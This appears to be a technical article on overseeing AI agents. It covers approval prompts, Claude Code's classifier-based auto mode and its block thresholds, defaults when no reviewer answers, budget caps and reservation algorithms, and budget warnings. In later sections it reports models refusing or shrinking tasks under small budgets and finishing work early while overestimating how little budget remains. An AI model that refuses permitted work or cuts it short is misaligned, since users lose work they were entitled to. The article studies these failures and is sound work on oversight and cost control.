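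Reviewers have an incentive to skim in either case. Reading a hundred prompts at two minutes each takes more than three hours and produces three rejections, while reading them at five seconds each takes about eight minutes. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces most prompts, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. Cursor, a competitor, has a similar product and a similar view. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

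Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A "turn" in that study lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, so it can contain many passes through the agent loop.

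Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. That is plausible, but some of the increase may be automatic, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer correct the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

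Watching also has limits. The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone running 20 agents can't watch them all, so at least some actions still need to wait for approval.

Those actions may be fairly rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the 20 agents in the earlier example took a combined 2,000 actions an hour and asked for approval only for the irreversible 0.8%, the reviewer would receive 16 requests an hour and could spend two minutes on each. However, the 0.8% is an average based on a model's classifications, and half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Agents that answer customers' emails all day would need approval far more often under the same rule.

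### Three blocks in a row or twenty in total

Claude Code's auto mode reduces approval prompts by having a second model, called a classifier, review actions in the user's place. Interactive terminal sessions start in this mode in recent versions. A single blocked action doesn't interrupt the run.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode pauses after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and the software goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit. *Choose a permission mode*, an earlier edition of the same manual page, explains that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks to zero. The total count carries over through the session and resets only after it reaches 20 and triggers a pause.

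The two counts detect different problems. Suppose each harmless action has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked by the classifier. The chance that three particular actions in a row are all blocked is one in a million, so three consecutive blocks almost certainly have a common cause. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which an administrator can supply. At the same error rate, a session would reach the total of 20 by chance after about 2,000 reviewed actions, so in a very long session that total may reflect only the session's length.

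Developers can also run Claude Code from a script, with nobody there to answer a prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote in an engineering post that such a run would end when it reached either threshold. Under the current rule, the software still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This prevents a few false blocks from ending a long job, but it also means the thresholds no longer stop a run when no user is present. Developers therefore need a separate limit on turns or money for these runs.

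Anthropic has a different rule for when the review itself fails. If its server is supposed to check an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop working on the user's current request.

### When nobody answers

Every approval request needs a default for when no answer comes. If developers don't choose one, the software may wait forever.

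| If nobody answers, the software | Suitable actions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Irreversible ones that can safely be late, such as a routine bank transfer | Everything that depends on the action is delayed |
| Ends the run and reports what is unfinished | Those on which the rest of the task depends | Somebody has to restart the work |
| Takes a reversible option | Those with a harmless substitute, such as saving an email as a draft | Somebody has to complete the action later |
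| Skips the action and continues | Those that the rest of the task doesn't need | The agent may waste effort on steps that turn out to need it |
| Carries out the action | Those that are easy to undo, or for which delay is more dangerous than a mistake | Nobody catches a mistake beforehand |

Claude Code uses several of these defaults. At an ordinary permission prompt, the agent waits for an answer. In a mode called dontAsk, the software denies anything that would need a prompt, and the agent continues with what it may do. In terminal sessions, a setting that Anthropic (2026) added in November also denies calls that would have waited for permission, and the agent moves on. In auto mode, the agent normally asks the user before it first tries to read a file outside the project's folders, but in a scripted run it reads the file without asking. Reading changes nothing on disk, so this default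 is reasonable for most files, though less so if the folders contain confidential records.

Waiting is usually the safest of the five defaults for software, but Waymo's outage showed that a car waiting in an intersection isn't safe, because it blocks traffic and perhaps a fire truck. Pulling over is the reversible option, and Waymo eventually told its fleet to do that. A car already in the intersection has to move before it can park, so it needs permission in advance to clear the crossing when it's safe. A similar problem can arise in software when an agent stops halfway through moving records from one database to another. The developer should require approval before the first irreversible step, while the agent can still wait without leaving anything half done.

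A late approval can also be wrong, even if the reviewer was careful. In the queue above, a reviewer might approve a purchase four hours after the agent asked for it, by which time the price has risen or another agent has bought the item. The software should therefore check that the details haven't changed before it acts, and ask again if they have.

An agent can also apply several defaults in sequence. An agent that answers customers could wait 30 minutes for approval of a reply and, if none comes, save the reply as a draft and go on to the next customer. The 30-minute deadline has to be set explicitly, because limits on turns and tokens don't count time spent waiting. If the agent asks to exceed a spending cap, the software should treat no answer as a refusal.

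## Enforcing a budget cap

A budget cap is a limit on tokens or money that blocks any call that would exceed it. It can work unattended, but only if code outside the model checks each call against the limit before the call runs. Several controls in account settings sound similar but offer less protection.

### What would have stopped the $50,000 loop

The accounting agent in Mandiant's case study made about 15,000 calls in an hour at $3.30 each, or roughly $14 a second. The table shows what five controls would have done, assuming each covered all of the agent's spending.

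| Control | What it does | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap of $100 on the run | Refuses any call that would take the run over $100 | Stops it after 30 calls, in about seven seconds |
| Spending alert at $100 | Sends a message | Doesn't stop it; if somebody acts on the message after half an hour, the loop has cost $25,000 |
| Rate limit of 1,000 requests a minute | Rejects requests that arrive too quickly | None, because the loop makes only 250 a minute |
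| Monthly account limit of $10,000 | Stops the whole account when the month's spending reaches the limit | Stops it after 12 minutes at the latest, plus any delay in billing, along with every other program on the account |
| "Spend no more than $100" in the prompt | Gives the model an instruction | Can't be relied on, because the model can still request another call |

A rate limit on tokens would have limited spending more effectively than one on requests. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard limit for most of its models is two million input tokens a minute. At $4 per million, that allows $480 of input an hour. The highest standard limit for those models allows $2,400 an hour, so a loop would take most of a day to spend $50,000 on input. Actual spending could be higher, because cached tokens don't count toward the limit and output tokens cost extra. A rate limit doesn't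 stop a loop, but it gives people more time to notice it.

Stating the budget cap in the prompt is the weakest control. The model usually has no access to what its calls cost, and software that compresses the history of a long run may drop the instruction.

A budget cap on a single run can take effect before the bill comes, because software can calculate the cost of each call as soon as the response arrives. Microsoft argues that a budget cap can't stop a runaway agent because the total is known only after the money is spent, but it is describing a monthly cap on a team or on an API key, the credential a program uses to make calls.

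### Reserving money before each call

Let C be the cap, S the amount already spent, and R the amount set aside for calls still in progress. For each new call, the software does the following:

1. It estimates e, the most the call can cost.
2. If S + R + e is greater than C, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it adds e to R and makes the call.
4. When the call ends, it subtracts e from R and adds the actual cost to S.

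The comparison in step 2 and the addition in step 3 have to happen as one operation that no other agent can interrupt. Otherwise two agents could read the same total before either has reserved anything.

The software can calculate the maximum cost of a call in advance, because it can count the input tokens before sending them and each request can limit the output tokens. A call with 100,000 input tokens at $4 per million and at most 16,000 output tokens at $20 per million can cost at most $0.40 + $0.32 = $0.72. If the model produces only 1,000 output tokens, the call costs $0.42 and the other $0.30 becomes available again. AgentLedger, a program that sits between an agent and the model provider, calculates this maximum and rejects the call if it would exceed the remaining budget.

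Step 3 adds only an amount that fits, and step 4 replaces it with one that is no larger, so S + R can never exceed C unless a call costs more than its estimate. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* describes a system that reserves $0.10 per request by default. If calls as expensive as the accounting agent's used that default, ten could start at once with $1 left in the budget and cost $33 in total.

Reservations matter most when many agents work at the same time. Suppose a run has a cap of $50 and has spent $45 when 20 sub-agents each prepare a $2 call. Without reservations, each sub-agent adds $2 to the $45, gets $47 and goes ahead. The 20 calls cost $40, which brings spending to $85. With reservations, the first call brings the total to $47 and the second to $49. The third would bring it to $51, so the software refuses it and the 17 after it.

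Some products leave this step out. liter-llm, a library for calling language models, has a "hard" limit that is best-effort when many requests run at once, according to a comment in its source code. The library records the cost only after each response, so requests in progress can together exceed the limit.

Reservations also tie up money that calls may not need. If each $2 call turns out to cost $0.50, refusing 18 of them leaves $4 of the budget unused. The software could make those calls wait instead. Each finished call would release $1.50 of its reservation, and seven calls in total could run before too little remained to reserve another $2.

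A program that crashes during a call might never release its reservation, so reservations need an expiry time. An example in runcycles' *cycles protocol* reserves $0.005 for up to 30 seconds. The expiry time should be longer than the longest call the software allows, or the money could become available again while the call is still running.

### Where caps leak

Even a correct algorithm fails if it misses some of the spending or if its total resets to zero. Retries often cause such resets. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* says that LiteLLM's gateway, software that passes a company's model calls on to the providers, tracks each session by an ID that the calling program supplies. If the program restarts a failed run under a new ID, the run gets a new budget. The session's spending counter also expires after an hour by default. If that hour starts with the first call, a $5 limit allows $5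 every hour, or $75 for an agent left running from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m.

Microsoft found a different cause of overspending in tests of TokenOps, its system for controlling what an agent run costs. A research agent and a summarizing agent ran in separate processes, and each kept its own count starting from zero. A $2 cap on the run therefore allowed $4 of spending, although every test passed. Microsoft replaced the two counts with one shared ledger. By default, TokenOps still reads a local copy of the total before each call and updates the shared one afterwards, which is faster. Agents in different processes could therefore still act on an outdated total, as the 20 sub-agents did. A stricter setting reads the shared total before every call, which adds a short network delay.

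An agent can overspend on paid tools if its cap counts only tokens. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* gives an example from Patrick Anderson of the consultancy Protiviti. A user asks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, for last night's sales. Copilot gets them from Salesforce, finds a problem and opens a ticket in ServiceNow, and all three companies charge by use. A cap on Copilot's tokens would not cover the Salesforce and ServiceNow charges. To include them, the software needs a maximum price for each tool call. Where the price is unpredictable, the software can at least limit the number of calls.

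A cap that relies on the provider's billing data takes effect late. According to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), Google's project caps for its Gemini models have a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for whatever they use in that time. The accounting agent would have spent about $8,300 in ten minutes.

OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* states that auto-reload, the kind of automatic top-up that contributed to Albergotti's and Jenkins's bills, is on by default during setup. Customers can set a monthly maximum for these purchases, but it doesn't limit how quickly an agent uses credit already in the account. Turning auto-reload off doesn't create an exact cap either, because calls can continue briefly after the credit runs out, and OpenAI deducts their cost from the next purchase.

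A cap can also stop working without an error. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway reads past spending from a database, so if an administrator sets a global budget without connecting a database, the gateway logs one warning at startup and then lets every request through. LiteLLM can also send requests to a second model, without an error, once the first has used up its budget. This keeps a customer-service chatbot available but would also keep a stuck agent running until the second model's budget runs out.

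### Account limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

An account limit covers some cases that a cap on a single run can't, such as someone using a stolen key. The table shows the limits in force in October 2026, as listed in Anthropic's page, OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google's *Billing* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

| Account | Monthly limit | At the limit | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
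| OpenAI | An alert or a hard limit, for the organization or one project | An alert sends a message; a hard limit makes requests fail | The customer has to turn the hard limit on, and it takes effect with some delay |
| Anthropic | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 by tier, none for custom accounts; customers can set a lower one | Requests fail until the next month or until somebody raises the limit | A limit on the default workspace may miss some agent sessions |
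| Google's Gemini API | $250, $2,000, or from $20,000 to $100,000 or more by tier; optional caps on projects | At the tier limit, service stops for every project on the billing account | Project caps lag by about ten minutes, and agent sessions may overrun them |
| Google Cloud spend caps | An amount the customer chooses, for one service in one project | New requests stop and those in progress finish | Enforcement is delayed, and the cap covers only certain services |

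The tier limits are too high to protect most customers from a loop. An Anthropic account with a $200,000 limit could pay for four $50,000 loops in a month. A customer-set limit is better, but it has to be high enough for a month of ordinary work, so a loop on the first night could use it all up and leave the company's other programs without service for the rest of the month.

Shorter budget periods reduce that loss. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that lets a company cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. The gateway refuses requests only after a developer has passed the cap, so the last accepted request can still exceed it.

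OpenAI's spending limits have changed and are worth testing. In *15th May 2024*, Willison (2024) welcomed a new project limit because OpenAI promised on its settings page to reject requests above it. Customers later complained in the forum threads *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* and *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI had turned its limits into alerts. One wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the change for projects. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user reported spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap, and others disagreed about how long ago the caps had stopped working.

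OpenAI now offers hard limits again, but says that spending can "slightly exceed" them. A user in the thread *Track usage and spend by API key* says the excess is 10% to 20% but gives no evidence. A developer can measure the excess by setting a limit of a few dollars on a test project and sending requests until they fail.

### TokenOps, AWS's guidance and LiteLLM's session limits

TokenOps gives each run an ID and attaches it to every call, including those made by sub-agents in other processes. Before each call, it checks the run's total against a set of fixed rules. No model takes part in this check, because Microsoft doesn't want the agent being controlled to decide whether it should stop.

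When spending reaches about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call's worst-case cost exceeds the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the permitted output or halts the run. After halting a run, it blocks all further calls until a person resumes the run.

Microsoft reports that across 27 scored trials, average spending per run fell from $0.068 without controls to $0.014 with TokenOps, a reduction of 79%. The number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Part of that increase comes from how success was defined, since a run without controls could complete its task and still fail by costing too much. Microsoft didn't score whether the answers were right, and a cheaper model prompted to finish quickly may give worse ones. It also compared TokenOps only with uncontrolled runs, so the trials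 don't show whether a plain cap would have done as well.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends separate budgets for each pass through the loop, each task and each day, with checks that run outside the agent's loop, in its design guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*. Each budget can stop spending that the others would allow. With a $20 limit per task, the accounting agent would stop after six calls. If other code kept restarting the task, a $500 daily limit would end the restarts after about 150 calls, in less than a minute.

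AWS also recommends slowing agents down as the daily budget runs low, so that a day with more useful work than usual doesn't end in a shutdown. Slowing the agent down wouldn't be enough to control a runaway loop, because even at one call a minute the accounting agent would spend nearly $200 an hour. AWS therefore reserves this measure for sustained heavy use and tells developers to cut off individual runaway sessions. AWS's companion page, *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, warns against both unlimited spending and restrictions so heavy that agents complete fewer tasks.

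LiteLLM's session limits are the simplest of the three. A developer sets a maximum number of model calls, a maximum cost, or both, such as 25 calls and $5. The gateway adds up the cost after each successful call and checks the total before the next one. The documentation for these limits doesn't describe reserving money for a call before it runs, and its sample error message shows a session that has spent $5.0032 against a $5 limit. That excess is trivial for one agent making one call at a time, but 20 sub-agents sharing a session could exceed the limit by the cost of 20 calls. Developers can make the gateway reject any call without a session ID, so that no call goes uncounted.

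| | TokenOps | AWS guidance | LiteLLM session limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the budget covers | One run, including sub-agents | Each loop pass, task and day | All calls with the same session ID |
| Before the limit | Cheaper model, shorter prompt or output | Slower calls | No change |
| At the limit | Halts the run until a person resumes it | Cuts off the session | Rejects further calls |
| Published results | 27 trials by Microsoft | None | None |

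All three publishers have something to sell. Microsoft released TokenOps as open source but sells cloud services and AI tools that companies use to run agents. AWS recommends its own products for nearly every step. LiteLLM sells an enterprise license, but advertises it for other features.

LiteLLM's session limit does much the same job as TokenOps's run budget when all of a run's calls carry one ID, so Microsoft's comparison with competing products also deserves some caution. It presents TokenOps as the only one of five tools that enforces a budget across a run. It lists LiteLLM's budgets as covering requests, projects and users, although Microsoft cites LiteLLM's "agent-session budgets" in its own reference list. TokenOps does differ from LiteLLM in that it adjusts a run before halting it.

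### What should happen at the limit

Suppose an agent is moving customers from one billing system to another. It creates each account in the new system and then closes the old one. If the cap blocks a model call between these two steps, both systems will bill the customer, and someone will have to find and repair the damage even though the cap worked as intended.

A cutoff at the account level can do more harm. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to disconnect a project from its billing account when spending exceeds the budget, which shuts down every service in the project, including free ones. The sample code labels the action destructive and only simulates it until the developer changes a setting. The repository *poweroff google cloud cap billing* warns that the shutdown can delete resources permanently. If the agent stored its records in the same project,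 the cutoff could destroy the evidence of which customers the agent had already moved. Spending may still exceed the budget, because the notification that triggers the shutdown arrives late.

According to Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Google Cloud's newer spend caps block new requests to one service without deleting anything or stopping the rest of the project. The developer still has to plan for half-finished work, because a cap could block the model before it closes a customer's old account, for example.

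One solution is to reserve part of the budget for shutting down. With a $50 cap, the software could stop taking on new work at $48 and leave $2 to finish work on the current customer. Better still, ordinary code can close the old account or delete the new one without a model call. Code can't recall an email, though, so a step that can't be undone should come last, or the software should reserve its cost together with the cost of the steps it depends on.

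The software should then save the run's state outside the agent, including the history, the files the agent changed, the last action it attempted and the amount spent. It should return any completed work with a label such as "incomplete: 340 of 500 customers moved", so other programs don't treat the result as final.

A budget cap error can itself start another loop. Anthropic returns the same error number, 429, and the same error type for a monthly tier cap as for a temporary rate limit, so an agent program that waits and retries after every 429 would keep trying until the next month. The failed calls cost nothing, but the run stalls without alerting anyone. Anthropic's response includes a more specific code, and OpenAI and LiteLLM also identify budget errors separately, so the program should check for these codes and stop when it finds one.

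Escalation works best when the person has a specific decision to make, such as whether to approve another $20 to move the remaining 160 customers. If they approve it, the software should raise the cap from $50 to $70 without resetting the spending counter. After somebody lifts a Google Cloud cap, it doesn't trigger again that month unless they also increase its amount.

A resumed run should first check whether its last action took effect, because a payment may have gone through just before the run stopped. The person deciding whether to add budget needs to see what the spending so far has achieved. If the record shows the auth.ts agent getting the same three failures after every edit, starting the database will help more than another $20.

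## Telling the agent how much budget is left

A budget cap stops a run even if the agent hasn't been told about it, but an agent that hasn't been told can't plan its work around the cap. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial on Anthropic's hosted agents, describes an agent that was told to write a brief on the market for software that monitors computer systems, and to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. Its instructions didn't mention that Avilla had set a cap of ten cents. In about 14 seconds, the agent made 11 tool calls, ten of them web searches, and the platform paused the run before the agent had started writing. The run cost 12 cents, slightly over the cap, because the platform checks spending only between model calls.

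The pause preserved the search results. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83. If nobody had raised the cap, the user would have had ten sets of search results and no brief. An agent told that it had ten cents to spend might have made three searches and written a page.

With a visible budget, the software tells the model how much it may use or how much is left. The agent can then finish in an orderly way, for example by closing a customer's old account before the budget runs out. But a visible budget doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, so an unattended run may also need a cap enforced in code.

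### Budget warnings on 217 video questions

*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the Chinese technology company Baidu that answers multiple-choice questions about long videos. The agent uses tools to read subtitles, describe scenes and examine selected frames. When it plans badly, its tool calls return nothing useful and it repeats them with little change. The useless results fill its context and make its next plan worse, and the run can end without an answer.

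The software allows 125 steps per run, or about 42 tool calls, since each call usually takes three steps. When the agent has used 65%, 80% and 90% of the steps, the software adds a message with the remaining budget and instructions to stop rechecking, settle conflicting evidence by majority vote and commit to an answer. When too few steps remain for another tool call, the software disables the agent's tools, so it can only answer.

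Yang and colleagues tested the warnings on 217 questions from five benchmarks. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to produce an answer to any of the questions. The researchers then ran the agent on a different model, Kimi K2.6, with and without warnings.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with no answer | 14.7% | 0% |
| Correct answers, counting missing ones as wrong | 35.0% | 43.8% |
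| Average tokens per run | 47,500 | 42,000 |

With warnings, the agent answered 95 questions correctly instead of 76, an accuracy gain of 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 15.2). Without warnings, it answered 185 questions and got 41.1% of them right. At that rate, answering the other 32 would have added about 13 correct answers, and guessing randomly among five options would have added about six. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the agent answering questions it would otherwise have left unanswered. Guessing on a multiple-choice test carries no penalty, but an agent deciding whether to send a payment should sometimes stop without an answer.

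The team's choice of questions limits the result. Every question had already caused one agent to fail, so the set contains far more loops than ordinary work would. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, it answered every question in the five benchmarks, so warnings could not have reduced the number left unanswered. Testing with Kimi does avoid one bias. If the team had rerun Gemini on its own failures, some runs would have succeeded by chance, with or without warnings.

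It is also unclear whether the experiment switched off only the warnings or the forced answer too. Disabling the tools near the limit is supposed to force an answer, yet 29 of the runs without warnings used up their steps and gave none. The other three unanswered runs hit tool errors. If the runs without warnings also lacked the forced answer, that difference could explain much of the gain credited to the warnings. The experiment also ran each condition only once.

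### Letting the budget steer a search

Software can also act on the remaining budget directly, without relying on the model to respond to a message. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by combining several facts from Wikipedia. Its method, the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), keeps several lines of research open as branches of a tree. After each step, the model estimates how much the result contributed, and the software adds this estimate to the branch's previous value. If the step contributed nothing, the software prompts the model to try a different approach. If the value passes a threshold, it prompts the model for an answer.

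The software chooses which branch to continue at random, but favors the more valuable ones. The probability of choosing a branch with value V is proportional to

V^(1/r),

where r is the share of the budget that remains. Tool calls and output tokens have separate budgets, and r is the smaller of the two shares. If one branch has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4, the probabilities change as follows:

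| Budget left | Exponent 1/r | Chance of continuing the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

The agent therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on its best branch. If it uses up its tool calls or runs low on tokens before any branch has produced an answer, the software picks the most valuable unfinished branch and makes the model answer from the evidence in that branch. The model receives only one hint about the budget, when it writes its opening plan.

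Li and colleagues compared BAVT with running an ordinary agent repeatedly until it had used the same budget, then taking the most common answer. With five tool calls per question, BAVT running on the model GPT-OSS-20B gave an exactly correct answer to 33.8% of questions, averaged over four benchmarks. Repeated runs scored 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with 20. On Qwen3-30B, BAVT scored 38.6% with five calls, while repeated runs scored 29.3% with 20.

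The team also added the parts of BAVT one at a time, using GPT-OSS-20B and ten tool calls. Repeated runs scored 26.8%, and a tree that chose branches without guidance scored 21.5%. Adding the critic raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and adding the budget exponent raised it to 38.8%. The budget exponent therefore accounted for 7.9 of the 12 points by which BAVT beat repeated runs. However, the token budget covers only output, so using a quarter of it may not cut the cost to a quarter.

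A finite budget guarantees that a loop ends, but not that it ends with an answer. Li and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, BAVT will probably reach the critic's threshold for answering. They assume that at least one path exists on which every step adds some minimum value. If that path needs K steps and the software chooses the right branch with probability at least p each time, the chance of failure is at most ε after

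M ≥ (K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)) / p

steps. For K = 3, p = 0.2 and ε = 5%, this gives 67 steps. The largest budget in the experiments allowed 20 tool calls, so the proof says little about why BAVT did well there. Reaching the threshold also doesn't make an answer correct, because the critic can be wrong.

Fang and colleagues built a controller on a similar tree search. At each step it chooses whether to search, split the question into parts or answer. It gives each option a score of roughly

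max(0, progress + structure − penalty) / cost.

"Progress" comes from the critic, and "structure" covers signs such as a missing link between two facts or a run that has started repeating. When the budget is tight, the penalty lowers the scores for searching and splitting, so the agent is more likely to answer. Other rules keep it from answering too soon, for example by requiring a minimum amount of searching on questions that need several facts. After the search, the software can correct the form of an answer, such as a "yes" that should be "no", without another model call.

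The budgets in this experiment were very small, from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. Any run that exceeded its budget counted as a failure. On Qwen3-32B, the controller beat BAVT in 15 of 16 combinations of benchmark and budget. It beat BATS, a method that puts the remaining budget in the prompt and relies on the model to manage it, in only ten. BATS did well at several of the larger budgets, and on the larger model Qwen3.5-122B, BATS or BAVT led in several cases. Telling the model how much budget is left can therefore compete with controlling the budget in code, although the methods also differ in other ways.

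Removing the budget penalty hurt the performance of Fang and colleagues' controller the most. With two tool calls and 300 output tokens, its average F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, fell from 0.52 to 0.38, below BAVT's score of about 0.41. In these results, the full controller beat BAVT by 15% to 40%, depending on the benchmark, but another comparison in the same paper gives gains of only 6% to 18%, so its overall advantage is uncertain.

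### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a way to give a model a token budget that it can see for a whole agent loop. The developer sets the number of tokens, and Anthropic's servers insert a marker showing the model how many remain. The servers update this marker during the run, whereas a budget stated in the opening prompt soon goes out of date. Only the model receives the countdown, so the developer's program has to keep its own count. As of June 2026, the feature was in beta on four models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and was not available in Claude Code.

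The budget covers the model's reasoning, tool calls and replies, as well as the tool results it receives. In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a project for security problems:

1. It uses 5,000 tokens on reasoning and a tool call, which leaves 95,000.
2. It receives a result of 2,800 tokens and uses 4,000 on more reasoning and another call, which leaves 88,200.
3. It receives a result of 1,200 tokens and writes a report of 6,000, which leaves 81,000.

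The developer's program resends the whole history with each call, but the countdown includes each token only once, so a task budget is a poor guide to cost. The auth.ts agent adds 2,000 tokens to the history on every turn. Over fifty turns, it would use up a task budget of 100,000 tokens, but the developer would pay for 2.55 million input tokens.

Developers can also distort the countdown by accident. A program can send the server the number of tokens remaining, but if it lowers that number on each call while also resending the full history, the countdown falls too quickly and the agent finishes early. A program that replaces the history with a summary does need to send the number, or the countdown restarts from the full budget.

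Anthropic calls a task budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends also setting max_tokens, which cuts off a response at a fixed number of output tokens. But max_tokens applies to each request separately, and an agent can make any number of requests, so limiting the total still requires a cap on the whole run.

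A very small task budget can also make a model do too little. If a coding task would take hours and the budget is 20,000 tokens, the lowest amount allowed, the model may refuse the task, attempt a much smaller version or stop partway. A developer could easily mistake this for an overcautious model or an overly strict guardrail. Anthropic advises raising the budget before looking for other causes, but doesn't report how often the problem occurs.

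### Finishing too early

The main objection to visible budgets is that a model may stop working with plenty of budget left. The best-known reports of this behavior involve a different limit, the context window. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached its context limit. People sometimes call this "context anxiety", although the reports describe behavior, not an emotion.

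*The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model took shortcuts and finished early when it believed it was near the end of its context window. It gave precise estimates of how many tokens it had left, but they were consistently too low. Part of Cognition's solution was to enable a beta version with a window of one million tokens. Kellogg's *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025) adds that the model summarized its work aggressively near the end of the window. Both are outsiders' accounts of Cognition's findings, and neither reports how often tasks ended early. Despite this problem, Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the new Devin was twice as fast as the old one and 12% better on the company's own tests.

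An agent may be right to stop when it has 5,000 tokens left. If it has 80,000 left but estimates 5,000, it gives up work it could have finished. An accurate countdown should help prevent this error, but it won't help a model that stops too early even when it knows how much budget is left.

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that summarizing the history wasn't enough, so its developers had the software clear the context and start a new agent with a document describing the state of the work and the next steps. The new agent starts with most of its context window free, but it loses anything the document leaves out. The software also has to carry the run's spending total over to the new agent.

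Newer models seem to have less trouble with the context limit, though the evidence is thin. According to daniel-guooo's *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, Anthropic found that early finishing was less severe with Claude Opus 4.5, which could work in one continuous session with automatic summaries, and that Opus 4.6 could complete a long build with even less supporting structure. Cursor still found that Opus 4.5 stopped earlier than GPT-5.2 on long coding projects, but didn't attribute this to a known limit. These accounts don't cover anything newer than Opus 4.6, so they don't show whether the latest models still finish early as their context fills up. But Anthropic's warning about small task budgets applies to later models, including Opus 4.8, so at least some of them still cut work short when a stated budget is clearly too small.

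Giving the warning late may reduce the risk. Yang and colleagues gave the first warning at 65% of the budget, and most runs ended before it could affect them. Lowering the limit from 125 steps to 75 moved the first warning from about step 81 to step 49. Accuracy was 41.9% with the lower limit and 43.8% with the higher one, a difference that could easily be chance. But answering video questions with fixed answers is a much shorter task than a day of coding, so a developer should test the effect on the agent's own work.

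A developer can test whether showing an agent its budget makes it stop too early by running the same tasks twice under the same cap, with the budget visible only the second time. Suppose the agent finishes 80 of 100 repairs when it can't see the budget and 65 when it can, and most of the additional failures end with half the tokens unused. The visible budget is then probably making the agent stop too early. If those runs end close to the cap, the agent isn't giving up early, and the developer should look for another cause.

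## Deciding how large the limit should be

Avilla's ten-cent cap was far too low for a brief that eventually cost $1.83, but a $100 cap would have allowed a long, useless loop. A rule from optimal stopping theory can be used to choose an amount in between: the agent continues while the expected value of one more attempt exceeds its cost.

### When to give up on a repair

Suppose a working repair is worth $50 to a developer and each attempt costs $2. The agent can solve 70% of such tasks, and each attempt at a solvable one has a 30% chance of success. The first attempt therefore has a 21% chance of success and is worth $10.50 on average.

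Each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't solve this particular task. After n failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability

0.3 × (0.7 · 0.7ⁿ) / (0.7 · 0.7ⁿ + 0.3).

The term 0.7 · 0.7ⁿ is the probability that the agent can solve the task but has failed n times. The 0.3 in the denominator is the probability that it can't solve the task.

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected value of the next attempt |
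|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | $10.50 |
| 4 | 10.8% | $5.39 |
| 7 | 4.8% | $2.42 |
| 8 | 3.6% | $1.78 |

The developer should stop after eight failures, because a ninth attempt costs $2 and is worth only $1.78. The $16 already spent doesn't matter, because past costs appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves this for an agent deciding whether to acquire another tool.

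With a limit of eight attempts, the agent solves 66% of tasks and nets an average of $23.78 per task. A limit of three nets $18.13 because the agent gives up on too many solvable tasks, and a limit of 20 nets $18.31 because the agent spends too much on hopeless ones. A limit of seven or nine would do almost as well as eight, so the developer only needs to get the limit roughly right.

The estimates behind the limit may be wrong by more than that:

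| Change to the example | When to stop |
|---|---|
| The agent can solve 50% of tasks | After 6 failures |
| The agent can solve 90% of tasks | After 12 failures |
| Each attempt at a solvable task succeeds 10% of the time | After 12 failures |
| Each attempt at a solvable task succeeds 5% of the time | Before the first attempt |
| A repair is worth $500 | After 15 failures |

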